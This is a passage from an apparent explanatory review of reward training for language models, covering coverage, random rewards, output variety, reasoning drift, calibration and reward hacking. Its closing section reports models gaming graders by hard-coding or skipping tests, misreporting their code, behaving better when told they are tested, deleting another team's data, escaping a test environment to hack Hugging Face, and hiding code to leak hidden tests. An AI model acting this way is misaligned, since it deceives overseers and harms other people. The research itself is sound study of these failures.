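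Clay and colleagues tested the effect of coverage directly by changing it before reward training began. Their task was the film quotation described earlier. They fine-tuned some copies of each model to produce it more often and trained others to avoid it. They then used a right-or-wrong reward, with a small deduction for extra text:

| Model | Version | Before reward training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
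| Qwen3-8B | Original | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned on the quotation | 42.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | Original | 3.5% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2-7B | Trained to avoid the quotation | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Original | 0.5% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Fine-tuned on the quotation | 14.0% | 98.7% |

A score of 0% means no successes in 10,000 samples. The 8-billion-parameter model failed when it started at 0% but succeeded when it started at 42.8%, so the result depended on its starting probability of success, not its size.

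The team then replaced the sparse reward with one based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the model's text into the target:

r = max(0, 1 − D/n)

where D is the edit distance and n is the length of the longer text. If the target were "box of chocolates", an answer of "box of chocolate" would need one change out of 17 characters and earn 0.94. This reward raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 0.5% to 48.8%. It also had a drawback, because near misses earned almost as much as exact matches. And it didn't rescue the 8-billion-parameter model, which never produced the quotation with either reward.

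### Partial credit on one AIME problem

Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment with a mathematics problem. It asks how many pairs of whole numbers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy

12x² − xy − 6y² = 0

The left side factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y). Setting the first factor to zero gives 51 pairs, and setting the second to zero gives 67. Both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 51 + 67 − 1 = 117.

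An AI judge looked for five milestones, from setting up the algebra to removing the duplicate pair. The milestones were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, so that later steps earned more. The right answer earned 1, and the common wrong answer of 118 earned 0.6. The reward also included deductions for going in circles and for not marking the final answer. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured its accuracy over 128 samples:

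| Version | Before reward training | After right-or-wrong reward | After partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Fine-tuned on the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Trained to avoid the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The original model failed with sparse rewards but learned to solve the problem when the reward carried more information, so such a failure needn't be a limit of the network or of reward training in general. Clay and colleagues also report that the model's solutions combined partial steps differently from the reference solution.

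They conclude that dense rewards can teach behaviour that the starting model almost never produces, but this experiment is weak evidence for that. The original model solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts, so it would succeed at least once in 128 attempts more than 99% of the time. By the pass@k standard, it could already solve the problem. Partial credit produced no right answers in the version that started at 0%. That version's average reward still rose to about 0.6, so it apparently learned much of the method without giving the answer it had learned to avoid.

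To build the reward, the designers also had to know both the solution and the likely mistake at the end. Developers can't do this for a problem nobody has solved, and doing it by hand for thousands of known problems would be expensive. Process reward models are a general substitute, but they are less accurate and a model can learn to exploit them. Finally, the model was trained and tested on the same problem, so the result doesn't show that it could solve similar ones.

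Factors other than coverage also matter. Training with the sparse reward raised the rate from 3.5% to 99.9% on the quotation, but only from 3.9% to 10.2% on the AIME problem. The experiments used different models, and a mathematical solution is harder to reinforce than a fixed string of words.

### When random rewards help

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that some Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong. According to Clay and colleagues, the training made a Qwen mathematics model use code in its reasoning more often, and the gains didn't appear consistently in other model families. A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must have come from something the model could already do.

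Clay and colleagues argue that the effect depends on the breadth of the prompts as well as the model. They gave answers random scores between 0 and 1 and compared training on 100 mathematics problems with training on 10,000 varied prompts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on two mathematics tests after training on the mathematics problems, but after training on the varied prompts it barely improved on one test and got worse on the other.

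One proposed explanation is that a model samples its most likely answers most often, so random rewards reinforce those answers most often. On a narrow set of prompts, this repetition strengthens the model's existing habits, which helps if those habits are good. On a broad set, random rewards reinforce many kinds of responses, and the model's probabilities spread out.

This account is incomplete, because likely answers also get low scores more often. If the reward r doesn't depend on the answer, the average policy gradient is

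E[r ∇ log π] = E[r] E[∇ log π] = 0

The second factor is zero for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update. So any consistent drift must come from another part of the procedure, such as clipping, or from random changes that add up over many steps.

Results for OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, also only partly fit the explanation. With broad prompts, its scores on all three tests collapsed after about 400 steps. With narrow prompts, its general knowledge and instruction-following stayed nearly intact, but its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 86% to about 32%. A model that usually gets these problems right should benefit from stronger habits, unless it did much worse on the 100 training problems. The broad and narrow prompt sets also differed in size and subject, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of breadth.

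Studies of whether training adds new abilities or improves the use of old ones need a control with random rewards. Without one, a higher score for a Qwen model on a mathematics test doesn't show that the model learned anything from the reward.

### A few decisive tokens

Comparing models token by token shows how little reward training changes. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team took text from reward-trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B and compared their next-token probabilities with the base model's at every position. They measured the difference between distributions p and q with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

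JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q)/2

This is zero when the two agree and never exceeds log 2. It was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for a version trained with GRPO, and at more than 83% for a stronger version trained with DAPO. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions.

To test whether the few large differences mattered, the team let one model write an answer but took the next token from the other wherever their probabilities differed strongly. The results on AIME 2024 were:

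| Main writer | Source of replacement tokens | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy without and with replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | GRPO version | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2%, over 25% |
| GRPO version | Base model | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5%, under 8.3% |
| Base model | DAPO version | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2%, over 44% |
| DAPO version | Base model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8%, under 8.5% |

A small share of tokens therefore accounts for the whole improvement. Accuracy changed gradually as the team allowed more replacements, so no single token was decisive. Most replacements looked reasonable to a human reader, yet they led to different lines of reasoning.

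Even where the models differed strongly, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three over 80% of the time for the DAPO version and over 90% for the GRPO version. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly concludes that training changes a model's output probabilities rather than its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

These findings fit the view that reward training redirects existing abilities, but they don't prove it. A solution can be very unlikely as a whole even if every token in it is plausible. If the base model gave the right token a 30% chance at each of 38 important positions, it would choose all of them about once in 10²⁰ attempts. This exaggerates the difficulty, because real problems have many acceptable solutions. But the swaps worked because the trained model chose the tokens, and the ability to choose among plausible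 tokens may be what it learned in training.

### Elicitation and discovery

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, frame the dispute in terms of a model's accessible support, the behaviour it can produce in practice with limited samples and computation. Training elicits an ability if it makes behaviour within this range more likely, and creates one if it extends the range. The type of training doesn't determine which happens. Supervised fine-tuning can create abilities if the examples contain something new, and reward training may only elicit existing ones.

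Eliciting an existing ability can still look like a sudden breakthrough. With rewards of 1 and 0, the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β multiplies the odds of a right answer over a wrong one by exp(1/β). Suppose the starting model writes the wrong answer a thousand times as often as the right one. At β = 0.2, the wrong answer is still about seven times as likely. At β = 0.1, the right answer is about 22 times as likely. Halving the penalty therefore makes the right answer the usual one, though the starting model could already write it.

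Li and Liu use the term "barrier-crossing discovery" only for solutions that require a series of unlikely intermediate steps. Reaching these solutions requires a change in how the model generates attempts, such as search, rewards for intermediate steps, or tools that bring in new information. The partial credit in *RL Grokking Recipe* fits this description, while most of the improvement that Yue and colleagues measured fits elicitation.

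Li and Liu acknowledge that the boundary between new and old abilities depends on how many attempts the starting model is allowed. If it needs 5,120 attempts to solve an AIME problem, it will fail with a limit of 1,000 but succeed with a limit of 10,000. Researchers who claim that training produced a new ability therefore need to state how many attempts the starting model had and what tools it could use.

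In 2026, AI systems proved or disproved several long-standing mathematical conjectures. Their training text couldn't have contained the finished proofs, so these systems can do more than retrieve known answers. That doesn't settle whether reward training adds new abilities, because a base model can also write things nobody has written before. The systems may also have succeeded because of better pretraining, longer reasoning, large numbers of attempts, and tools that search for or check proofs. To isolate the effect of reward training, researchers would have to compare a base model with its reward-trained version on the same open problems, using the same tools and number of attempts.

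Pass@k matters in practice when a program can check every proof. The system then needs only one correct attempt out of thousands, so a model that can occasionally solve a wide range of problems may be more useful than one that is usually right on a narrower range.

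## Variety, wording and stated confidence

Reward training changes what a model writes in ways that counting right answers, even over many attempts, doesn't measure. The model's answers are usually less varied afterwards, its reasoning can be harder to read, and it may state a guess as a fact. A reward for right answers alone favours repeating one good answer over giving several, does nothing to keep reasoning readable, and favours guessing over admitting doubt.

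### How one answer takes over

Researchers measure variety with entropy:

H = −Σ π(y) log π(y)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Entropy is zero when the model always gives the same answer and highest when it gives every answer equally often. In the earlier example with four answers, only C and D were right:

| Model | Probability of C | Probability of D | Average reward | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
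| Before training | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.14 |
| Gives C and D in their original ratio | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Always gives C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average reward doesn't favor the second row over the third. Exact ties are rare with a learned reward, though. If C scores 0.81 and D scores 0.80, always giving C scores higher on average than any mixture of the two, because any use of D lowers the average. A KL penalty would keep both answers in use, but developers often drop it.

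Even when C and D score the same, training reinforces C more often because the untrained model writes it more often. About 27% of eight-answer groups from the untrained model contain no C, while about 66% contain no D.

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads probability across possible outputs, not how good those outputs are. Clay and colleagues trained OLMo 3 with random rewards. With broad prompts, its test scores collapsed and its entropy jumped. With narrow prompts, its entropy fell slightly, meaning it became more certain, even as it got worse at school mathematics. The rise in entropy with broad prompts came soonest in the base model, later after supervised fine-tuning, and later still after preference training.

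### Raters' taste for the familiar

Readers of machine-written fiction may notice the same names recurring. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) gives the example of Elara in stories by Google's Gemma models. It also cites a study that traced the loss of variety to preference training, finding that DPO reduced variety while supervised fine-tuning preserved it. After preference training, 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, got answers that all meant the same thing. Some of that agreement is welcome, since many of these questions have only one true answer.

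Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute the loss of variety more to the raters than to the training algorithm. People tend to prefer familiar text, which the paper calls typicality bias. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), when two answers are equally correct, raters favour the one to which a base model assigns a higher probability. Even a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would therefore have the same bias.

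A little algebra shows how much this can matter. Suppose the reward is an answer's quality plus a familiarity bonus of α log π_ref(y). The optimum under a KL penalty of weight β is then proportional to

π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(quality/β)

If α equals β, training squares the original probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. Three equally good jokes that started at 60%, 30% and 10% would end at 78%, 20% and 2%. Lowering β would concentrate the probability further on the first joke.

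Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to prompt the model for several answers with a probability for each, then have a program sample from them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." The benefit may come mostly from asking for several answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested the original prompt against a plain request for many answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request scored 92.8% for coverage and the original prompt 77.6%. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the scores were 92.4% and 89.3%. With either prompt, the model can still produce much of the variety that disappears when a user asks for one answer at a time.

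*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models are more varied than the text they are meant to match, and that supervised fine-tuning can correct both too little variety and too much. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that training after pretraining made models' writing more predictable but barely changed which writing they preferred as judges, so a model that writes predictably doesn't necessarily favour predictable writing by others.

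### Strategy collapse

Concentration also affects how models solve problems. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained small models on mathematics with five common recipes, two of which included a KL or similar penalty. Accuracy rose for a while, then dropped abruptly.

They explain the drop by grouping solutions into strategies. Two solutions belong to the same strategy if making one more likely also makes the other more likely, and training on other solutions affects both similarly. This definition uses only the effects of training, but it roughly matches what people would call a method. Solutions reinforced each other far more when an AI judge said they used the same method than when it said they used different ones.

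Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the learning rate and the length of solutions, reward training puts nearly all the probability on one strategy per problem. They also argue that good accuracy requires a minimum number of usable strategies, so this concentration must eventually make accuracy collapse. This argument is less convincing, because a model with one reliable method for each problem could still be accurate. Models from 1.7 to 72 billion parameters all had at least the predicted minimum, but that doesn't show that having fewer causes a collapse.

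The argument that a KL penalty can't prevent concentration also has a weak point, because it treats each method as a single option with one average reward. Suppose two methods start out equally common and succeed 90% and 80% of the time. With a KL coefficient β of 0.01, the better method would then become about 22,000 times as common as the other. But the exact KL optimum reweights individual solutions rather than whole methods. It would keep the correct solutions from both, so the better method would be only about 1.13 times as common. Real training probably falls somewhere in between, because a model can't fully tell in advance which of its solutions will succeed.

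The remedy's results are stronger evidence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro suggests four methods for each problem, and the model in training tries all of them. An extra penalty applies when the probability of one method's correct solutions rises faster than the others'. On the 2026 AIME competition, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy to 56.7%, compared with 43.3% for GRPO with or without a KL penalty. GRPO with the suggestions but no balancing penalty also reached only 43.3%, so the suggestions alone don't explain the gain. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gap is about four problems. With 128 attempts per problem, the lead over the other training setups was much larger, up to 32.6 percentage points.

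The researchers also propose a warning signal that measures how much the updates from a group of answers point in the same direction. It equals 1 when the updates are unrelated and the number of answers when the updates are identical. In their runs, it crossed a threshold of 1.013 well before accuracy fell.

### Rewarding a set of answers

Developers can reward variety directly by scoring several answers together. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026), a model reasons once, then lists three different answers, and its reward is the number that are correct. Repeating an answer earns nothing extra, and the format rules forbid it.

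The team trained Qwen3-8B in this way on medical cases with several plausible diagnoses. They compared it with a model trained to give one diagnosis, from which they took three separate samples:

| Measure | One answer, sampled three times | Three answers together |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses: coverage of correct answers | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Diagnoses: accuracy of one chosen answer | 50% | 42% |
| Diagnoses: tokens used | 1,191 | 677 |
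| Python tasks: correct programs per set | 0.98 | 1.35 |
| Python tasks: accuracy of one chosen answer | 29% | 49% |

When each model gave 30 diagnoses per case, the model trained on sets produced about eight different ones and the single-answer model about four. Asking the single-answer model for three diagnoses raised its coverage only to 0.67. Training on sets made the first diagnosis less accurate, however, which matters to a user who will read only one.

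The variety in the Python programs is partly superficial. The team counted two programs as different if their code was structured differently. In one published example, two of the three programs compare the lengths of two numbers written as text, and the only difference is that one stores that text first.

### Matching human writing

Another approach is to reward a model for writing that resembles human work as a whole. Damani and colleagues trained models to write short stories this way. An AI judge compared each story with a human one, and the model was rewarded when the judge preferred its story. More than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones, and about 30% were overwritten. Measured by entropy across 15 features such as genre, pacing and tone, these stories varied less than those from any other method tested.

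The team then added a second network, called a discriminator, that learned to tell human stories from the model's. They multiplied the judge's reward by the discriminator's estimate that a story was human. If the discriminator looks only at one feature and learns it perfectly, that estimate is

D = h / (h + m)

where h is the share of human stories with the feature and m is the share of the model's. At 10% and 50%, an ominous story gets 0.17. A story with any other tone gets 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64. Between two stories that both win over the judge, the less gloomy one therefore earns almost four times as much. As ominous stories become rarer, this advantage shrinks, and it disappears when the model matches the human rate.

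With this method, the model's stories won 22% of comparisons against human stories, up from 2%, according to a different, stronger judge. Training on the judge's reward alone won slightly more comparisons but produced far less varied stories. Even the strongest KL penalty that Damani and colleagues tried didn't bring the stories as close to human ones as this method did. They suggest that this is because tone is a property of the whole story, while the penalty applies to each token. In bug fixing, the discriminator kept the edits small while the share of working programs rose from 50% to 65%.

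The method needs a good collection of human examples and a careful choice of input for the discriminator. When the discriminator was given the full stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the model's stories fluctuated during training. Results were better when it was given short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead.

### Reasoning that only has to work

Under an outcome reward, two pieces of reasoning that lead to the right answer equally often earn the same reward on average, even if one is clear English and the other is private shorthand. The reward therefore neither encourages nor discourages unreadable text.

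*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) studies the result, which it calls language drift. A mild example from Anthropic's Claude models is "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means only owners can merge. In a more extreme case, an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 found reasoning with fragments such as "Ear illusions".

They define drift as the average, over prompts, of

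KL(human ‖ π)

where "human" stands for the probability that people would write each piece of reasoning and answer. They then compare what the two kinds of training allow. Reward training permits unlimited drift, because the reasoning can move anywhere without lowering the reward. Supervised fine-tuning has a finite limit. If its loss never rises above its starting value, the model can't make any text in the example distribution vanishingly unlikely.

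That limit can be too loose to matter in practice. Suppose there is one prompt, the starting loss is 100, and a passage has a one-in-a-million probability among the examples. The argument then guarantees only that the passage's own loss stays below 100 million. The definition also counts some harmless changes as drift. If people explain a solution in two equally clear ways and the model uses only one, its drift is infinite, even though every word is readable.

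### Harder tasks, stranger reasoning

Sullivan and Koller expect a model's language to drift mainly on tasks that are new to it. Reward training can simply make existing solutions more common if the base model can already solve a problem, but if it can't, the search for a working method may also lead to unusual language.

They tested this on GSM8K with three base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, training each with rewards and with supervised fine-tuning. To measure readability, they gave three other models the first part of each solution, without the question, and asked them to guess the answer it was heading for. They repeated this with longer and longer parts. The table gives the area between the resulting curves, where a negative number means that the reward-trained model's reasoning was harder to follow:

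| Model | Accuracy before reward training | Accuracy after | Readability gap | Gap at similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Before training, the models sometimes gave the right answer and then invented another question, which lowered their measured accuracy. Qwen did this often, so about two thirds of its measured improvement came from learning to stop after answering. It had little new to learn, and its reasoning stayed readable. Llama and Gemma had to improve at the task itself, and their reasoning became harder for other models to follow. In one Llama solution, the model confused the price of a dog with the cost of grooming it.

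The pattern fits the hypothesis, but three small models tested on one set of problems can't establish it. The models differ in family and skill as well as in how new the task was to them. The reward-trained models were also compared with copies trained on tidy worked solutions, so part of the gap may reflect how easy the copies' output is to read rather than how much reward training changed the models. Qwen shows no gap, which suggests that readability isn't the whole explanation.

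Separate runs of the same experiment also changed the models in different ways. For both Llama and Gemma, reward-trained copies were worse at predicting one another's answers than fine-tuned copies were. If this holds for larger models, a second model trained on the same problems may not be able to follow the first one's reasoning.

### Must better reasoning become unreadable?

Sullivan and Koller prove, in their third theorem, that for any limit on drift, a looser limit would allow a higher reward. This appears to support their conclusion that developers must accept more and more drift to keep advancing with this kind of training.

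The Australian example shows why this doesn't follow. People answer "Canberra" 60% of the time and "Sydney" 40%, and suppose that the model writes no reasoning at all. Here is what happens to the drift as the model improves:

| Probability of "Canberra" | Average reward | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.18 |
| 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 3.01 |

Drift grows without limit as the reward approaches 1, as the theorem implies, but the model's output is always the name of a city. Drift grows because the model has stopped making a common human mistake. A limit on drift would force the model to keep making that mistake some of the time.

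Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their theorem can come entirely from the answers, but they reply that this still counts as a change in language. On a problem that people usually get wrong, a model that kept the usual human reasoning but gave the right answer would be using the words in a new sense. But the model could write the sound reasoning that people produce only occasionally. The theorem assumes that people have some chance of writing every possible text, so wherever a readable solution exists, a model can approach the maximum reward by giving only that solution.

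Their experiments didn't test whether making reasoning readable lowers performance in practice, but there is some evidence that it does. Sullivan and Koller note that R1's performance suffered when DeepSeek made its reasoning more readable by rewarding it for keeping to one language. They also cite a 2025 study by Jose in which removing the illegible parts of models' reasoning made their answers considerably worse, so those parts were probably useful. Neither result shows that an equally effective readable version couldn't exist. Developers can also encourage readability by first training on readable worked solutions, as DeepSeek did with R1, though directly penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning carries its own risks.

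### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time. Likelihood training encourages this, as with the model that gave "Canberra" a probability of 60%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities GPT-4 gave to its answers closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but matched it less well afterwards.

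Calibration doesn't prevent hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know". But when the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday "if you know", it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

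Right-or-wrong scoring encourages such guesses. A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 on average, and "I don't know" earns 0. If a wrong answer costs 0.5, a guess with probability p of being right earns

p − 0.5(1 − p)

This is positive only when p is above one third, so a guess with a 20% chance of being right now loses 0.2 on average. A penalty of t/(1 − t) sets the threshold at confidence t, so the penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%.

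The effect on GRPO is easy to see. Suppose a model answers a question eight times, with two right guesses, four wrong ones and two admissions that it doesn't know:

| Answer | Advantage with no penalty | Advantage with a penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right guess | +1.73 | +1.63 |
| Wrong guess | −0.58 | −0.82 |
| "I don't know" | −0.58 | 0 |

Without the penalty for wrong answers, training discourages admitting ignorance exactly as much as being wrong. With the penalty, guessing and admitting ignorance earn the same average score, because one third of the model's guesses are right. Training then neither encourages nor discourages admitting ignorance.

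Kalai and colleagues criticize public tests, which developers want their models to do well on. Nine of ten popular tests, including GPQA and SWE-bench, give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but may still rate that response below a fair answer that contains made-up facts. Kalai and colleagues want test questions to state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can adjust how cautious it is.

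Penalizing errors during training, like penalizing length, can teach a model to stop attempting problems it rarely solves.

### Making honesty the best report

Instead of choosing between answering and abstaining, a model can give an answer with a stated confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this with the reward

r = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

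p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the expected reward otherwise, so reporting p honestly is always best. The expected reward for an honest report is p², which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model is also rewarded for giving its best answer. An answer with a 20% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.04 if the model states 20% confidence and −0.45 if it states 90%.

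The reward needs the c because without it a model could earn the maximum of 0 by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence, while an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would earn −0.24 on average. Replacing the squared error with a logarithmic penalty causes a similar problem even when c is included. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would then earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

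The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on questions about a set of paragraphs, some of which lacked the necessary facts. They measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
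| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the right-or-wrong reward, the calibration error equaled the share of wrong answers on both sets of tasks, as one would expect if the model stated nearly 100% confidence every time. Its calibration error fell on the trained task because it was right more often, not because it stated lower confidence. The confidence reward brought the calibration error on that task close to zero with almost no loss of accuracy.

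Confidence scores can have low calibration error and still be useless. On the trained task, where about 62% of answers were right, giving every answer 62% confidence would have produced almost no calibration error. Damani and colleagues therefore also checked how often a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one. This happened 69% of the time with the confidence reward and 50% of the time, the same as chance, with the ordinary reward. The scores trained with the confidence reward are informative, but they often fail to separate right answers from wrong ones.

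The reward affected calibration much more than the instruction to analyse uncertainty did. Adding that instruction to the ordinary reward-trained model lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. On unfamiliar tasks, the confidence-trained model was still overconfident and sometimes assigned high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right.

### Confidence in newer models

Guessing remained common in 2026. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of their argument in *Nature*, say that the problem persists even in the best models. The website Live in the Future lists results from that spring on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Of the questions each model failed to answer correctly, GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 86%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on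 50% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 36%. Newer models have since replaced these three, and these hallucination rates don't show which part of training made the difference. But the wide range supports the view in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can decline to answer.

Puri and colleagues tested confidence rewards on the newer Qwen3-8B, training it to give a single answer. The table gives its calibration error:

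| Task | Right-or-wrong reward | Reward with confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Questions with missing evidence | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Short Python programs | 0.56 | 0.53 |

The method worked very well for diagnoses and hardly at all for programs. It also worked less well when the model had to give three answers to the questions with missing evidence, where the calibration error for its first answer was 0.31. The model's three confidences tended to add up to 100%, although all three answers were usually wrong. A total well below 100% would have been more accurate and received a higher reward, but the model didn't learn this during training.

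## Gaming the grader and what it teaches the model

Reward training raises the score a model gets from a grader, and sometimes the easiest way to raise it is to do something the designers never wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Mild forms include flattering a rater and adding an empty sentence to satisfy a rubric. A model that works with files and tools can go much further, for instance by disabling a test that its program fails. If training rewards such tricks, the model may learn a more general lesson that can carry over to situations where nobody is checking.

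### A boat that never finishes the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known example, in which a program learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners with the game's score as its reward. Players score by hitting targets along the course, not by making progress towards the finish. OpenAI had assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players.

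The training procedure worked correctly here, since it raised the average score, but that score was the wrong one to train on. OpenAI noted that imitating human players would have avoided the problem, because nearly all of them try to finish the race.

Coding models can also game the grader. Suppose a task asks for a function that sorts any list, and three tests check it. A model could write a real sorting function, or it could write three lines that recognise the three test lists and return the expected results. It could also mark the tests it fails so that the testing software skips them. Each approach earns a reward of 1, but only the real sorting function can sort other lists.

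*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* reports a subtler case in logic puzzles. A model is given a set of trains, some heading east, and has to state a general rule such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained with verifiable rewards often listed each train's direction instead of finding a rule. The list passes a checker that only tests whether the answer sorts the given trains correctly, but it can't be used to predict where a new train will go. The paper attributes this to the models exploiting the checker, not to a failure to understand the puzzle.

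### Why flawed tasks reinforce cheating

A checker that accepts a cheat gives it the same reward as a real solution, so training reinforces whichever passes more often. On hard problems, that is usually the cheat. Suppose a model attempts a difficult programming task honestly 95% of the time and succeeds in 10% of those attempts. The other 5% of the time it writes code that recognises the tests, which always passes. If the model trains only on its passing answers, as in STaR, each round multiplies the ratio of cheats to honest attempts by ten:

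| Rounds completed | Attempts that cheat | Attempts that pass | Attempts that really solve the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 14.5% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 34% | 41% | 6.6% |
| 2 | 84% | 86% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 98% | 98% | 0.2% |

A developer who watched only the pass rate would see excellent progress. On an easier task, where honest attempts succeed 90% of the time, cheats would make up only about 7% of attempts after three rounds.

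Tests that reject working programs, like those OpenAI found in its audits of coding benchmarks, can be even worse, because if only cheats can pass a task's tests, training on that task rewards only cheating.

The example also assumes that the model cheats occasionally before training, since otherwise there would be no cheats to reinforce.

### How often current models cheat

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat much less than their competitors on a test that the AI security company Gray Swan released in December 2026. The test runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). It counts as cheating any tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the model should respect. In one case, an agent that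 had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives these rates:

| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
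| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

Models from these two companies took the first seven places. There were only 25 scenarios, so small differences at the top mean little, but the gap between 4% and 50% is far too large to be due to chance.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports less reassuring figures from another test, a benchmark still in development, on which Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. Fable 5.2 hardly cheated in most environments, and its behaviour looked so honest that peralice at first suspected the graders of raising false alarms. On closer inspection, the model had misreported the numbers its code used, in ways that materially changed what the solution did. It also exploited a flawed task from TerminalBench 4.0, a public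 test of coding agents.

Models may also behave better when they are told they are being tested. In an environment designed to elicit cheating, peralice added one sentence describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the pattern holds more widely, a low cheating rate on a test that a model recognises will understate how often it cheats in ordinary use.

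Serious cases occurred in 2026. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, which tests models before release, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested on one of its standard set-ups. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

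### Hacking and seeking

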